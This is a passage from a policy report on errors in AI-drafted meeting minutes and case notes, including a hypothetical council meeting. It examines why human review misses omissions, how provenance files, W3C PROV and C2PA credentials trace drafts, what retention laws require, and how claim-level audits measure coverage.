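None of these studies followed one institution's AI-drafted records for years. The two hospital studies each cover six years, but they examined notes that people typed, pasted or filled in from templates. We are therefore inferring from studies of copied notes, laboratory rewriting and AI agents that AI distortions accumulate in an institution's records. Any accumulation would also depend on how many errors people catch.

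Witnesses such as Reid can ask for a change when the committee approves the minutes at its next meeting, provided they read them closely. Later, a resident may appeal against a decision or an auditor may ask for the evidence behind it, which gives officials a reason to look beyond the summary. Other records also help, such as the bus company's timetable, a local reporter's notes or an email Reid sent that evening.

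Patients often help correct their medical records. Grattan and colleagues cite research in which up to a quarter of patients found errors in their records. In *Patient and caregiver perceptions of electronic health records interoperability in the NHS*, almost all focus group participants described correcting or completing their records during appointments. Some felt uncomfortable being the final check on accuracy, because they lacked medical knowledge or couldn't remember every detail.

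Kwon's experiments show why a second source matters. When the agents had only a stored note and were told to distrust it, they referred every case to someone else, even when the note was right. When they could also check a reliable directory, all three models tested made the correct decision every time. Eastmere could use the timetable as its second source, but not the briefing, which came from the same summary.

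A correction also has to reach the copies. Kwon's memory tools updated a person's status when the correction came up in the same conversation, but kept the old status when the change happened elsewhere. Steinkamp and colleagues warn that copies of an error can multiply until nobody can correct them all. If Reid gets the minutes amended after the briefing has gone out, the search assistant may still find the uncorrected briefing.

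People are most likely to challenge a record when they know it is wrong and can see that it harms them. A patient who has never had a blood clot can dispute the entry. The night-shift cleaners who can't reach Park Road may complain about the bus, but they have no reason to ask for the minutes to be corrected, because they don't know anyone warned the committee.

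## Why human review misses distortions

Human review before filing is the best chance to correct an AI draft. MHCLG and Kingsland's city manager both rely on it, but Kingsland still passed fees that its water superintendent questioned.

### Proofreading and checking

Proofreading means looking for faults visible in the draft itself, such as a misspelled name or a contradiction. Checking means comparing the draft with the source or the reviewer's memory. A reviewer can proofread a draft carefully without checking it against either.

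Suppose Eastmere's clerk receives this AI draft: "The committee approved the move to Park Road. Officers will report back by 13 June. Members discussed transport, and the council will run a late minibus." A proofreader would find nothing wrong with it.

| Fault | What the clerk sees | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The minibus is an invention | A promise the clerk may not recognize | Memory, or a search of the transcript |
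| The date is wrong | A plausible date | Memory or the recording, since the transcript has the same error |
| Reid's objection has become a topic | A true statement | Memory, or that part of the transcript |
| The fire inspection is missing | Nothing | Memory, or a full reading of the transcript |

The clerk can see the invented minibus in the draft and question it. The draft doesn't mention the fire inspection, so the clerk has to remember it unprompted or go looking for it. This is a serious weakness of human review if omissions are more common than inventions, as they probably are in medical notes.

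The errors a clerk catches also depend on which document the clerk starts from. A clerk who checks each sentence of the draft against the transcript will catch the minibus but not the missing inspection. To catch that, the clerk has to start from the transcript and check whether each decision, condition and objection appears in the draft. At 240 words a minute, a 400-word draft takes less than two minutes to read and a 6,500-word transcript takes 27. Reading every transcript in full would use up much of the time the tool had saved.

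### How social workers check AI notes

The best evidence about review in working institutions comes from *Scribe and Prejudice*, a February 2026 report by the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British research body. The report covers AI transcription in social work at 17 local authorities in England and Scotland. The team conducted 39 interviews, mostly with social workers who had used the tools, and the rest with senior managers and outside experts. Oliver Bruff, one of the institute's researchers, presented the findings in CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*

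Many of the social workers were enthusiastic. Some said the tools halved the time they spent producing documents, while others saved only two or three minutes at a time. They felt more present in conversations because they no longer had to take notes. Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* quotes one who said, "I can't imagine doing my job without it."

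Even the enthusiasts had seen errors. One AI-generated note said that a client had shown signs of suicidal thinking, which the client had never mentioned. The social worker noticed and removed the claim. Other errors reached official files, including wrong names and, in one child's file, an irrelevant conversation about someone's cat. One social worker called the tool's language about children "horrific" and spent a lot of time correcting it.

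These examples all involve text that was on the page, as one would expect if reviewers mostly proofread, since a worker who overlooked an omission couldn't tell an interviewer about it. Similarly, Parker (2026), an associate director at the institute, warns in *Scribe and prejudice?* that a slight but persistent gender bias may be harder to spot than a plain inaccuracy. A social worker who reads one woman's summary can't see how the tool would have described a man with the same needs.

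Some social workers checked drafts line by line and saved no time. Others spent two minutes looking for glaring errors, then pasted the text into the council's system. Two minutes is enough to read about a page, but not to compare it with an hour's conversation.

These interviews can't provide an error rate because nobody compared a sample of records with the recordings. Councils' own evaluations mostly measure time saved. No interviewee reported AI errors getting into their own records, but some reported seeing possible errors in colleagues' work. If the interviewees were typical, some of them were probably overconfident about their own records.

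The tools may also weaken the memory that reviewers depend on. A social worker who takes no notes has no separate account to compare with the draft. Some interviewees valued the tools for recording details they might otherwise have forgotten. But a reviewer who doesn't remember a detail in the draft can't easily tell whether it was forgotten or made up.

### Who is responsible for errors

Social workers are formally responsible for what the tools write. According to CASCAIDr (2026), a British organization focused on legal rights in social care, the tools are designed so that a document cannot move forward until a worker has signed it off. Social workers accept this as part of their professional duty. The institute warns that they could face professional or legal consequences for the software's mistakes. Bruff says it is unclear whether the worker, the council or the model's developer should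 answer for a wrong decision based on such a mistake.

Managers can make thorough checking difficult. One manager wanted to test whether AI would let social workers make two home visits a day instead of one, which could use up the time they need for review. Even so, Parker accepts that AI notes could be as good as or better than those a stretched social worker would write.

Dumfries and Galloway Council in Scotland tries to avoid this pressure. Its head of social work, Stephen Morgan, said in the CELCIS webinar that the council hadn't introduced its tool to cut costs and that staff must edit every note. Managers then check that records are personal to the family and don't look as if AI wrote them. This may improve the writing, but a manager who wasn't at the meeting can't see what is missing from the record. Making records look less like AI's work also removes a clue that could make later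 readers more careful. The Ada Lovelace Institute instead recommends making AI-generated care records clearly identifiable.

The public appears to care a great deal about review. At the same webinar, Jed Meers of the University of York described an experiment in which English carers read about an assessment of someone's care needs. They rated the process much lower when the description mentioned an AI summary but not a social worker checking it. When it did mention a check, they rated the process as more transparent than one with handwritten notes, though worse for privacy. Mentioning a check was enough to reassure them, but in practice a check can take anywhere from two minutes to an hour.

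Concern has since spread to the courts. Hilborne's *Family justice “at risk from AI transcription tools”* (2026) reports a warning that social workers' use of the tools is "impacting the integrity of written documents". The institute had also called for clearer guidance. The government published guidance in November and announced it in the Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026).

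### Trust in the tool

People may check less when they trust the tool more. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 examples of using AI at work. They found that the work had shifted toward verifying information and fitting AI output into a larger task. Workers who were more confident that AI could do a task reported less critical thinking, while those who were more confident in their own ability reported more.

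This is a correlation between self-reports. Trust may reduce scrutiny, but people may also trust AI most with easy tasks, which need less thought. The analysis accounted for features of the task and the user, which makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. People who put in less effort also don't necessarily miss more errors.

According to *A CHI 2025 paper recently went viral; my summary is below*, the workers' reasons for thinking critically included the quality of the work and fear of consequences such as losing their job. Obstacles included low motivation, not knowing AI's limitations and being unable to improve its output. Minutes probably give people little reason to make the effort, because they are a routine chore and a condition missing from them may cause no trouble until the clerk has moved to another job.

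### Errors planted in drafts

To measure how many errors reviewers miss, researchers need drafts with known errors. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the replies contained an error. The physicians could edit each reply before "sending" it, and the researchers checked whether their edits had removed the errors.

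epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal properly with the errors in the drafts. If that range applies to each error, the detection rate was only 25 to 35 percent. The errors included factual inaccuracies as well as potentially harmful omissions, so reviewers can miss a mistake even when it is visible on the page. Even so, 75 percent of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

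Physicians sent between 35 and 45 percent of the faulty drafts without any edits. If all 20 physicians received each draft, seven to nine of them sent each one unedited. Another four to eight must then have edited the draft without fixing the error, so an edit is poor evidence that anyone checked the draft.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for information oneself, could explain why some drafts went out unedited. Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, could explain why some physicians changed the wording but kept the draft's mistaken account of the case.

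The experiment doesn't prove either explanation. All the physicians worked from AI drafts, so we can't tell how many similar mistakes they would have made writing their own replies, and haste could have produced the same result. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) cites related research in which knowledge workers with AI assistance were more likely to give incorrect solutions to a task beyond the system's abilities, which suggests the help made their judgment worse. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) explores measuring AI's influence by how closely a person's text resembles the AI's. Close resemblance isn't always a bad sign, though, because the AI draft may have been right.

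The study tested 20 physicians on four errors, so its detection rate is also only a rough guide to other settings. A clerk who attended the meeting has an advantage over the physicians, who worked on simulated cases. But checking a reply against one message is much easier than checking a page of minutes against an hour of talk.

Doctors look more careful in everyday use. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in live trials they used few of the AI drafts and edited nearly all of those they sent. But Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that physicians may spend longer editing an AI reply than they would need to write one, which gives a busy reviewer reason to either discard the draft or skim it.

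In August 2026 the patient watchdog Healthwatch England reported that AI scribes were getting drug names and diagnoses wrong. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, counts 27 such tools in use, none regulated as a medical device. According to Guillaud (2026), in *La transcription automatique en ses limites*, patients often spotted the mistakes themselves, which suggests that the clinicians had missed them. Guillaud also cites a researcher who expects more errors when several people take part in a consultation, as they do in committee meetings.

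### Meeting recaps and attendance

If people skip meetings because they expect an AI recap, fewer of them will be able to correct the minutes, since they can't remember a condition they didn't hear. The best test so far is a randomized trial of M365 Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for office software, which can summarize meetings. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 6,000 workers at 56 firms, which assigned a limited number of licenses at random. All four researchers work at Microsoft.

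Workers with a Copilot license attended about as many meetings as those without one and spent about as much time in them, but were slightly more likely to miss the beginning or end. Without Copilot, people joined an average of 1.71 scheduled meetings a week at least five minutes late and left 1.72 at least ten minutes early. Regular use of Copilot raised these figures by 0.12 and 0.11, or about one extra late arrival every eight weeks and one extra early exit every nine.

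Even these small changes may not mean that fewer people witnessed each meeting. Copilot could have made meetings more efficient, so that they ended early for everyone. The trial also tested all of Copilot's features together, so it can't isolate the effect of recaps. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), a companion paper, found a slight rise in the number of meetings attended. Attendance at large meetings rose only at the start of the trial, probably because firms were holding Copilot training sessions.

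So far, then, there is little evidence that recaps keep people away from meetings. Most of the participants' colleagues had no license, so the effect could be larger once everyone expects a recap. The data also covered only activity, so they can't show whether someone who stayed in the meeting was listening.

Copilot changed people's role in another way at one firm. Staff used to take turns writing their own parts of a document. Now they all attend a meeting about the subject, Copilot drafts the document from the transcript, and they only review the draft.

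### Formal approval of minutes

Committee approval gives minutes a second review, by several witnesses with different interests. Reid is more likely than the clerk to notice that the bus is missing from the minutes.

Suppose each member who reads Eastmere's draft has a 30 percent chance of noticing that it omits the fire inspection, roughly the physicians' detection rate. If all nine read it and notice independently of one another, the chance that at least one speaks up is

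1 − 0.7⁹ = 0.96

If only three people read the draft, the chance that someone notices the missing objection falls to 66 percent. If Reid is the only person who would notice, the chance is 30 percent, or zero if Reid doesn't attend the meeting or doesn't read the draft.

The 96 percent figure is optimistic, because members don't notice distortions independently. They all read the same fluent draft several weeks after the meeting, and each may assume that someone else has checked it. If they received the AI summary on the evening of the meeting, they may by then remember the summary better than the discussion.

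Approval also makes a text authoritative, so a committee that approves minutes without reading them makes it look as if someone has checked the draft. Nobody appears to have measured how many errors approval catches in AI-drafted minutes. Case notes usually don't get even this second review, because one worker signs them off.

### What could make review better

Four inexpensive practices might help. The evidence for them is thin, and none has a known test on AI-drafted minutes.

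| Practice | What it could catch | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Checking on the day of the meeting | Any fault, while memories are fresh | No known direct test |
| Naming one responsible reviewer | Any fault the reviewer has time to look for | Common in social work, where checking still varies widely |
| Linking each sentence to its source | Inventions and changed wording | No known direct test on minutes |
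| Writing down the decisions before opening the draft | Missing or altered decisions | Experiments on similar methods in AI-assisted writing |

Naming a reviewer probably helps, since fear of consequences was one of the reasons people gave for thinking critically. But the social workers were already responsible by name, and some still spent only two minutes on a draft. A council would also have to set aside time for the review and say what it should include.

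Source links make it quicker to check a sentence in the draft, but a condition the draft leaves out has no link to check. Links could even make reviewers less careful. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites earlier findings that people may rely on AI systems just as much, or more, when the systems explain their output than when they don't, because the explanations increase people's confidence. Links could similarly reassure a clerk who never clicks on them.

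Writing the decisions down before reading the draft is meant to reduce anchoring and catch omissions. It is a simple version of what researchers call a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think before they accept an AI's answer. *Who Thinks First?* explores a design that unlocks the AI's output only after the user has engaged with the task. At Eastmere, the clerk could write "Park Road if fire inspection passes; report 30 June; Reid, last bus at seven" before opening the draft. This takes a minute, and the clerk can then look for each item in the draft and see what it left out.

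Note-taking used to provide some of this checking. Morgan recalled that social workers and their supervisors would pause a conversation to write down an agreed action, and that some staff estimated they lost 30 to 40 percent of the time in complex meetings to manual recording. The AI tool removed those pauses, which staff welcomed. But pausing also let both people confirm what they had agreed, and it produced a note that didn't depend on the software. A short list written after the meeting would restore the independent note in much less time, though a clerk who thinks objections don't belong in minutes would still omit Reid's.

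## Keeping sources, drafts and edits traceable

If the clerk and the committee both miss an error, someone can still find it later, provided the council has kept the material they worked from. The approved minutes alone don't show whether the software mistranscribed a date, the model left out a condition or the clerk cut an objection. Finding out requires a record of the minutes' provenance, meaning their sources, who or what wrote them, and what changed.

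### A provenance file for one set of minutes

A small file stored with the minutes can hold this history. The table shows what Eastmere's file could contain if the shelter meeting took place on 12 May.

| Item | Eastmere's entry | What a later reader can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Source and hash | Reference numbers and hashes for the recording and the transcript | Whether a surviving copy is the one behind the minutes |
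| Model and version | The speech recognition software and the language model, with version numbers | Which other minutes may share a fault |
| Prompt or template | The full text of the committee template | Whether anyone asked the model to include objections |
| First AI draft | The summary exactly as the model wrote it | Which errors came from the software |
| Human edits | Fire inspection added; 13 June changed to 30 June; "Members discussed transport" deleted | What the clerk corrected and what the clerk removed |
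| Approver | The clerk, then the housing committee | Who can answer questions about the text |
| Dates | Draft 12 May, edits 14 May, approval 9 June | How fresh the reviewers' memories were |
| Links | A transcript passage and a time in the recording for each decision | What people said before the committee decided |

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character code, and changing a single letter of the transcript changes the code. If a recording is deleted, its hash could confirm that a copy on the chair's laptop is genuine, but it can't bring the recording back. The council should store the hash where someone who can alter the recording can't also alter the hash.

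The first draft and the edits are most useful together. At Eastmere, the model reduced Reid's objection to three words and the clerk then deleted them. A reader who had only the final minutes couldn't tell what the model had cut and what the clerk had cut. The difference matters because the council could fix the model's shortening with a new template and the clerk's deletion with a rule on minuting dissent.

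An edit log doesn't show how carefully anyone read the draft. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), police departments that use the company's AI report writer can require officers to change a minimum amount of text before submitting a report. An officer could reach the minimum by swapping synonyms. If the department keeps both the AI draft and the submitted report, a supervisor can at least see whether the changes corrected anything.

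The model's name and version matter once someone discovers a fault. Fox and colleagues found that one scribe left out diagnoses, and a clinic that used it would need to know which notes the scribe had drafted. Even a one-line label can make such a search possible. When the digital rights group EFF asked police agencies for their Draft One reports in 2025, the sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, located more than 3,000 by searching for a disclosure it required in each one. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, replied that they couldn't produce a list.

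A link to a transcript can mislead. Eastmere's transcript gives the date as "thirteenth of June" and the minutes give it as 30 June, so a reader who followed a link to the transcript would conclude that the clerk got the date wrong. A link to that moment in the recording would show which date was spoken.

The text in such a file takes up far less than a megabyte, and 45 minutes of compressed speech takes up about 20 megabytes. Storage cost is therefore a poor reason not to keep them, and the serious objections to doing so are legal.

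### Describing the history in W3C PROV

Eastmere's clerk can read this file, but a search assistant needs the same information in a standard form. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published one called PROV in 2013. It has three basic types. An entity is a thing, such as a recording or one version of the minutes. An activity is something that happens over time and uses or produces entities, such as transcribing. An agent is a person, organization or piece of software with some responsibility for an activity.

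PROV then connects them with a small set of relations.

| PROV relation | Example from Eastmere |
|---|---|
| used | The summarizing used the transcript |
| wasGeneratedBy | The first AI draft came out of the summarizing |
| wasAssociatedWith | The language model took part in the summarizing |
| actedOnBehalfOf | The language model worked for the clerk |
| wasDerivedFrom | The first AI draft is based on the transcript |
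| wasAttributedTo | The committee is responsible for the approved minutes |

PROV allows software to be an agent, but the fourth relation matters for accountability because it lets the council state which person the software was working for. Each version counts as a separate entity, so if Reid later gets the minutes amended, the old text stays in the history.

The main benefit comes from following the wasDerivedFrom links. A search assistant could use them to detect that Eastmere's briefing and policy both come from the AI summary and therefore don't confirm it. Someone who corrected the summary could follow the links in the other direction to find both documents.

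PROV works only if people or software record each step. If an officer copies a paragraph from the minutes into an email, and a colleague pastes it from there into a report, the PROV record will not show the copying unless one of them adds it.

### What a signed credential can prove

Anyone with access to a provenance file could rewrite it, but digital signatures make such changes detectable. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, publishes the best-known standard for signing a file together with its history. It calls the result Content Credentials. People mostly use them for images and video, but PDFs can carry them too.

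To sign Eastmere's minutes, the council's software would list facts about the file, such as which program created it and who edited it, add a hash of the file, then sign the whole package with a secret key. A certificate links that key to the council. A reader's software recalculates the hash and checks the signature. The check fails if anyone has changed the file since it was signed, for example from "30 June" to "30 July".

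A valid signature therefore shows that the file hasn't changed since the holder of the council's key signed it, and that the signer stated this particular history. With a trusted timestamp, it also shows that the file existed by a certain time. It doesn't show that the history is true, because a signer could list a clerk as the author of a text that a model wrote and the signature would still be valid.

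A valid signature also doesn't show that a record is accurate. Suppose the council signs the AI summary, which omits the fire inspection and gives the wrong deadline, 13 June. Every check would still succeed, because the software tests only whether the file has changed since the council signed it, not whether it matches what happened at the meeting.

A missing credential is little reason to distrust text. If someone copies three sentences of signed minutes into an email, the words normally arrive without the signature, so the reader has to check them against the signed file.

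### A transcript nobody could vouch for

In April 2026, Judge Thurston declined to consider Otter transcripts in a dispute between two motel companies. Camarillo Hospitality, a franchisee, had accused its franchisor, G6 Hospitality, of withholding booking money in breach of a court order. The court told the two sides to meet and narrow their dispute. Camarillo then submitted Otter's automatic "transcripts" of that video meeting and argued that they contained admissions by G6.

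According to Lathrop GPM's *California Federal Court Orders Hospitality Franchisor to Show Cause Regarding Civil Contempt*, G6's lawyer replied that the transcripts instead proved that someone had recorded him without the consent California law requires. The court found that both sides knew little about how Otter worked or whether its record was trustworthy.

The ruling did Camarillo little harm because, as Buchalter's *Camarillo Hospitality LLC v. G6 Hospitality LLC* (2026) explains, nobody disputed that G6 had failed to release $406,958 on time. The court ordered G6 to pay within 48 hours or show why it wasn't in contempt. Losing the transcript would have done much more harm to a party without such an undisputed fact.

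Courts don't reject all AI transcripts. eDiscovery Today's *AI-Generated Transcript Mistake Doesn’t Impact Court Ruling* (2026) describes a criminal case in which the government supplied an AI transcript of a police interview that no court reporter had checked. The judge treated it as a convenience for following the audio, and a mistake in it didn't affect the ruling. Judges may be stricter when a transcript has to stand alone. Internet Cases reports that a magistrate judge refused to let a plaintiff replace stenographers with AI at 13 depositions (sworn interviews before trial), although the plaintiff expected to pay $1,500 for each instead of $4,000.

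The Camarillo court could have used a provenance file to find out which software made the transcript, where the recording was and whether anyone had compared the two, but the file wouldn't have solved the problem of consent.

### Duties to keep drafts

California's *Penal Code section 13663* requires police reports written with the help of AI to name every AI program used and include the sentence "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The officer must also sign to confirm that they have reviewed the contents and that the facts are correct. The section comes from SB 524, which became law on 10 October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB524* (2025). It has been in force since January 2026.

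The police agency must also keep the first draft "for as long as the official report is retained". The law defines a first draft as "the initial document or narrative produced solely by artificial intelligence". For the same period, the agency must keep an audit trail that identifies the person who used the AI and any footage used for the report. EFF supported the bill because the first draft lets judges and defense lawyers see which parts the officer wrote.

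Unlike Eastmere's provenance file, the law doesn't require the prompt, the model's version or a hash. The audit trail must identify the footage, but this section of the law doesn't itself require the agency to keep the footage as long as the report. LegiPlex shows that an earlier version of the bill would have required agencies to keep every draft. The difference matters because Draft One lets an officer ask for a longer or shorter draft, add details, or discard the draft and try again. If the officer uses the third attempt, a lawyer who compares the first draft with the final report will see the model's later changes mixed with the officer's own.

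Officers can also dictate or type extra details for Draft One to include in its text. Axon says the product logs that an officer did so but doesn't store the words. If a threatening gesture appears in the draft but not in the recording, nobody can tell from the log whether it came from the officer or the model.

California's law may already have changed Axon's Draft One. In 2025, an Axon manager said the tool deliberately didn't store original drafts because the company didn't want to create "more disclosure headaches" for its customers. EFF predicted that California departments would have to get Axon to change this, save drafts themselves or stop using the tool. Axon's May 2026 guide includes a section on an "Original AI-generated draft retention report", so the company appears to have added a way to keep them. EFF reports that Utah's law, by comparison, requires a disclaimer and a signed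 accuracy check.

National archives leave more to each agency's judgment. NARA's August 2026 guidance says that prompts, outputs and audit trails may be federal records, but that using AI doesn't create a record "in and of itself", FedScoop reports. NARA limits the guidance to the Federal Records Act, so it doesn't cover what an agency must keep for a lawsuit or delete for privacy.

The National Archives of Australia recommends using risk to decide which outputs, prompts, inputs and sources to keep. Under this approach, agencies may class preliminary drafts and automated summaries as low-value and destroy them, unless they carry higher risk or serve as final records (RIMPA, 2025). The Government of Western Australia's *Artificial intelligence and record keeping* (2026) adds that people must oversee disposal and that it must follow the official retention schedule. In a New Zealand government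 example, a team summarizes its internal meetings from audio and may need to keep the summary itself.

Judging AI drafts one at a time undervalues them, though it makes sense for ordinary drafts. An officer who assesses each AI draft separately could reasonably destroy them all, because the first draft of one routine meeting's minutes has almost no value once the clerk has corrected it. But several hundred of these drafts, stored with the final minutes, may be the best evidence a council has of what its tool tends to get wrong.

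### The case for deletion

Lawyers have good reasons besides avoiding embarrassment for wanting recordings deleted, starting with privacy. Someone at the shelter meeting might mention a guest's illness, which the minutes would leave out but the recording would keep. European and British data protection law limits organizations to the personal data they need for a stated purpose. If the council recorded the meeting to write its minutes, that purpose arguably ends when the committee approves them.

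Deleting every copy of a recording prevents later leaks and misuse, but the council may not have the only copy. Thomas and Pregasen warn that meeting data usually passes through a vendor's servers, and that the contract may allow the vendor to keep it and train models on it. Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026) reports that plaintiffs in lawsuits against Otter allege that its assistant recorded meetings without the necessary consent and used the recordings for training. In August 2026 a judge dismissed some of the claims but let others proceed, including those about interception and voice data, according to Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026).

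The second reason is litigation, where the other side can often demand a machine transcript, including its errors and any offhand remarks, and needs only one damaging sentence. Several people who were at the meeting have at least agreed to the approved minutes.

Parker Poe's *Your AI Notetaker Is Still Listening* (2026) describes a New Jersey engineering company that dismissed an environmental scientist in a video meeting while an AI notetaker was running. After she left the call, a director said the company should replace her with "a relatively strapping young man". The notetaker automatically emailed her a link to the transcript, and she has sued for gender discrimination.

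The third reason is legal privilege, which lets people keep confidential discussions with their lawyers out of court. Sharing a conversation with an outside AI service may weaken it. Western Growers' *Lessons Learned* (2026) reports that in *United States v. Heppner* a court refused to protect documents that someone had made with Anthropic's Claude and later shared with a lawyer. Other judges have been more protective, and the ABA Journal mentions a Detroit judge who wouldn't make a woman without a lawyer hand over her ChatGPT sessions about her case and a Colorado judge who protected similar material. These rulings concern chatbots, not AI notetakers in meetings, so a council's lawyer can't be sure how a court would treat a recorded legal briefing and has reason to advise against recording one.

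People may also speak less freely if they know the recording will last. Together these arguments make a strong case against keeping every recording indefinitely, but a weaker one for deleting everything quickly. The New Jersey transcript was a disaster for the company, but without it the scientist might never have learned of the remark. A recording can also protect an institution, for example by proving that a committee did attach a condition to its approval.

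Deletion also leaves any distortions in the minutes as the official account. The riskiest policy may be to delete the audio and keep the unchecked transcript, though this is tempting because the transcript is smaller and easier to search. The transcript could still embarrass the council in a dispute, and after the Camarillo ruling the council couldn't count on a court accepting it as evidence in the council's favor.

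### Compromises

Several arrangements would keep some of the evidence for some of the time.

| Arrangement | What it preserves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed retention with automatic deletion | Every source, for a limited time | Problems may come to light after the deadline |
| Restricted access | Every source, for a few authorized people | The recordings are still open to disclosure in a lawsuit |
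| Keeping only the linked passages | The words behind each recorded decision | Nothing survives about what the minutes left out |
| Keeping a random sample | Complete sources for a few meetings | Most individual disputes would have no recording |

Thomas and Pregasen recommend short default retention periods with automatic deletion, longer periods where there is a justified need, and access limited by role. Access controls would have helped the New Jersey company more than a short retention period, because the notetaker sent the link automatically.

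Under Eastmere's six-month rule, the recording from 12 May would be deleted in November, two months before the night-shift cleaners complain. A better rule would tie deletion to the decision, for instance by keeping the recording until the shelter has been open at its new site for six months. Eastmere could still delete recordings of routine decisions after six months.

Any deletion schedule needs a way to pause it. Clifford Chance advises that once litigation is contemplated, an organization has to suspend routine deletion of potentially relevant material, including AI-generated records. Deleting that material can lead to court penalties. The schedule should also cover transcripts, chat histories and files that the software created automatically, or the council may delete its own copy while another remains.

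Samples serve a different purpose. Suppose the council holds 200 meetings a year and keeps the sources of 20, which software picks at random before anyone knows which meetings will be controversial. If the tool makes a certain kind of error in one meeting out of ten, the chance that at least one sampled meeting contains it is

1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88

A sample of recordings from one meeting in ten is useful for checking the tool, but nine out of ten complaints would still concern a meeting with no recording. The sample would need the same access limits and notice to participants as any other recording. If the council left out meetings with legal advice to protect privilege, it would learn nothing from the sample about how the tool handles those meetings.

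The council could reduce the privacy risk further by comparing each sampled recording with its minutes soon after the meeting, saving the results and deleting the recording on the normal date. Later readers would then have to trust that comparison, because nobody could repeat it.

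## Comparing records with their sources

A council that keeps a recording, a first draft and the final minutes still needs someone to compare them. In this report, a diff-audit is a systematic comparison that looks for changes in meaning. The name comes from the diff, a tool programmers use to compare two versions of a file. Most word processors have one too, often called "compare documents".

### What a text diff shows

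A text diff typically finds the longest series of words that two versions share in the same order, then marks everything else as deleted or added. If a model tidies "Officers must report the result by 30 June" into "Officers aim to report the result by 30 June", the diff marks "must" as deleted and "aim to" as added. A diff is instant and exact, and it catches one-word changes that embeddings can miss.

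A diff is therefore the right tool for comparing two drafts, such as an AI draft and the clerk's edited version, or a policy before and after a grammar correction. But it marks a new comma the same way as a deleted "must", and it usually shows a moved paragraph as one deletion and one addition. If a model has reworded every sentence, the diff marks most of the page and the reader has to compare the meanings unaided.

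A diff is almost useless for comparing a transcript with a summary. Eastmere's transcript has 6,500 words and its minutes have 400. Even if every word of the minutes came from the transcript, the diff would mark 6,100 words, or 94 percent of the transcript, as deleted. It would mark Reid's objection in the same way as a remark about the heating. The diff also couldn't match "Members discussed transport" with "the last bus to Park Road leaves at seven", because the two have no words in common.

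Real meetings have similar proportions. *Findings of the Third Automatic Minuting (AutoMin) Challenge* (Shinde, Besacier and colleagues, 2025) reports on an automatic minute-taking competition. For its English project meetings, transcripts average 6,555 words and human-written minutes average 429.

### Comparing claims instead of words

A claim-level audit compares what the two texts assert, however they word it. It has six steps.

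1. Settle what the record should contain. Eastmere's rule might be decisions, conditions, deadlines, and objections with their reasons.
2. Go through the source and list every claim the rule covers, before reading the record.
3. Look for each claim in the record and label it kept, changed or missing.
4. Go through the record and label as added any claim that the source doesn't support.
5. Note the direction of each change, such as firmer or more tentative, broader or narrower, harsher or milder.
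6. Have a second person label some of the same meetings without seeing the first person's labels.

The order of steps 2 and 3 matters because an auditor who has already read the minutes will tend to list what is in them. Step 5 lets auditors look for drift later, since a count of errors doesn't show whether they are mostly in the same direction.

The auditor should check dates, sums, names and negatives against the recording. Anyone who relied on Eastmere's transcript would label 13 June as kept.

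The table applies these steps to the AI draft that Eastmere's clerk received, which included the invented minibus, and to the approved minutes.

| Claim in the recording | Weight | AI draft | Direction of change | Approved minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The committee agreed to move the shelter to Park Road | 3 | Kept | None | Kept |
| The move depends on the fire inspection | 3 | Missing | The decision sounds unconditional | Kept |
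| Officers will report by 30 June | 2 | Changed to 13 June | Earlier | Kept |
| Reid objected that the last bus leaves at seven | 1 | Changed to "Members discussed transport" | Vaguer and milder | Missing |
| Some late workers may not be able to get there | 1 | Missing | The objection loses its reason | Missing |
| Nobody mentioned a minibus | None | Added | The problem looks solved | Absent |

Some labels depend on judgment. The draft's statement that the committee "approved the move" is arguably wrong without the condition. The table records the lost condition once, in its own row. An auditor who also marked the decision as changed would count one fault twice, so auditors need a written rule for such cases.

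### Weighted coverage

The weights in the table say how much each claim matters. They allow the auditor to calculate weighted coverage, the share of the important content that reached the record:

coverage = Σ*wᵢkᵢ* / Σ*wᵢ*

Here *wᵢ* is the weight of a claim and *kᵢ* is the credit given for how the record treats it. The credit is 1 if the claim is kept and 0 if it is missing. If the claim is changed, the credit is 0.5 when what remains is true and 0 when it would mislead a reader, as the wrong date would. The AI draft therefore scores (3 + 0 + 0 + 0.5 + 0) / 10, or 35 percent. The approved minutes score 8 / 10, or 80 percent.

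The result depends on the weights. If the committee decided that an objection matters as much as a decision and gave Reid's objection a weight of 3, the approved minutes would fall to 67 percent and the AI draft would rise to 38 percent. The committee should choose the weights before anyone audits a record. Otherwise, whoever runs the audit can pick weights that favor the clerk or the software.

Coverage doesn't count additions, so removing the minibus from the AI draft would leave its score at 35 percent. The auditor has to report additions separately, and here they make up one of the draft's four claims. An average can also hide a serious loss. In minutes with 30 claims, omitting the fire inspection might lower the score by only a few points, so the audit should list every missing condition.

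### Comparing certainty in pairs

The label "changed" is too coarse for a claim that has lost a "may". An auditor can instead use Belem and colleagues' paired comparison, showing a reader or an LLM judge both versions of the claim, unlabeled and in both orders. If the answer changes with the order, the auditor counts the result as a tie.

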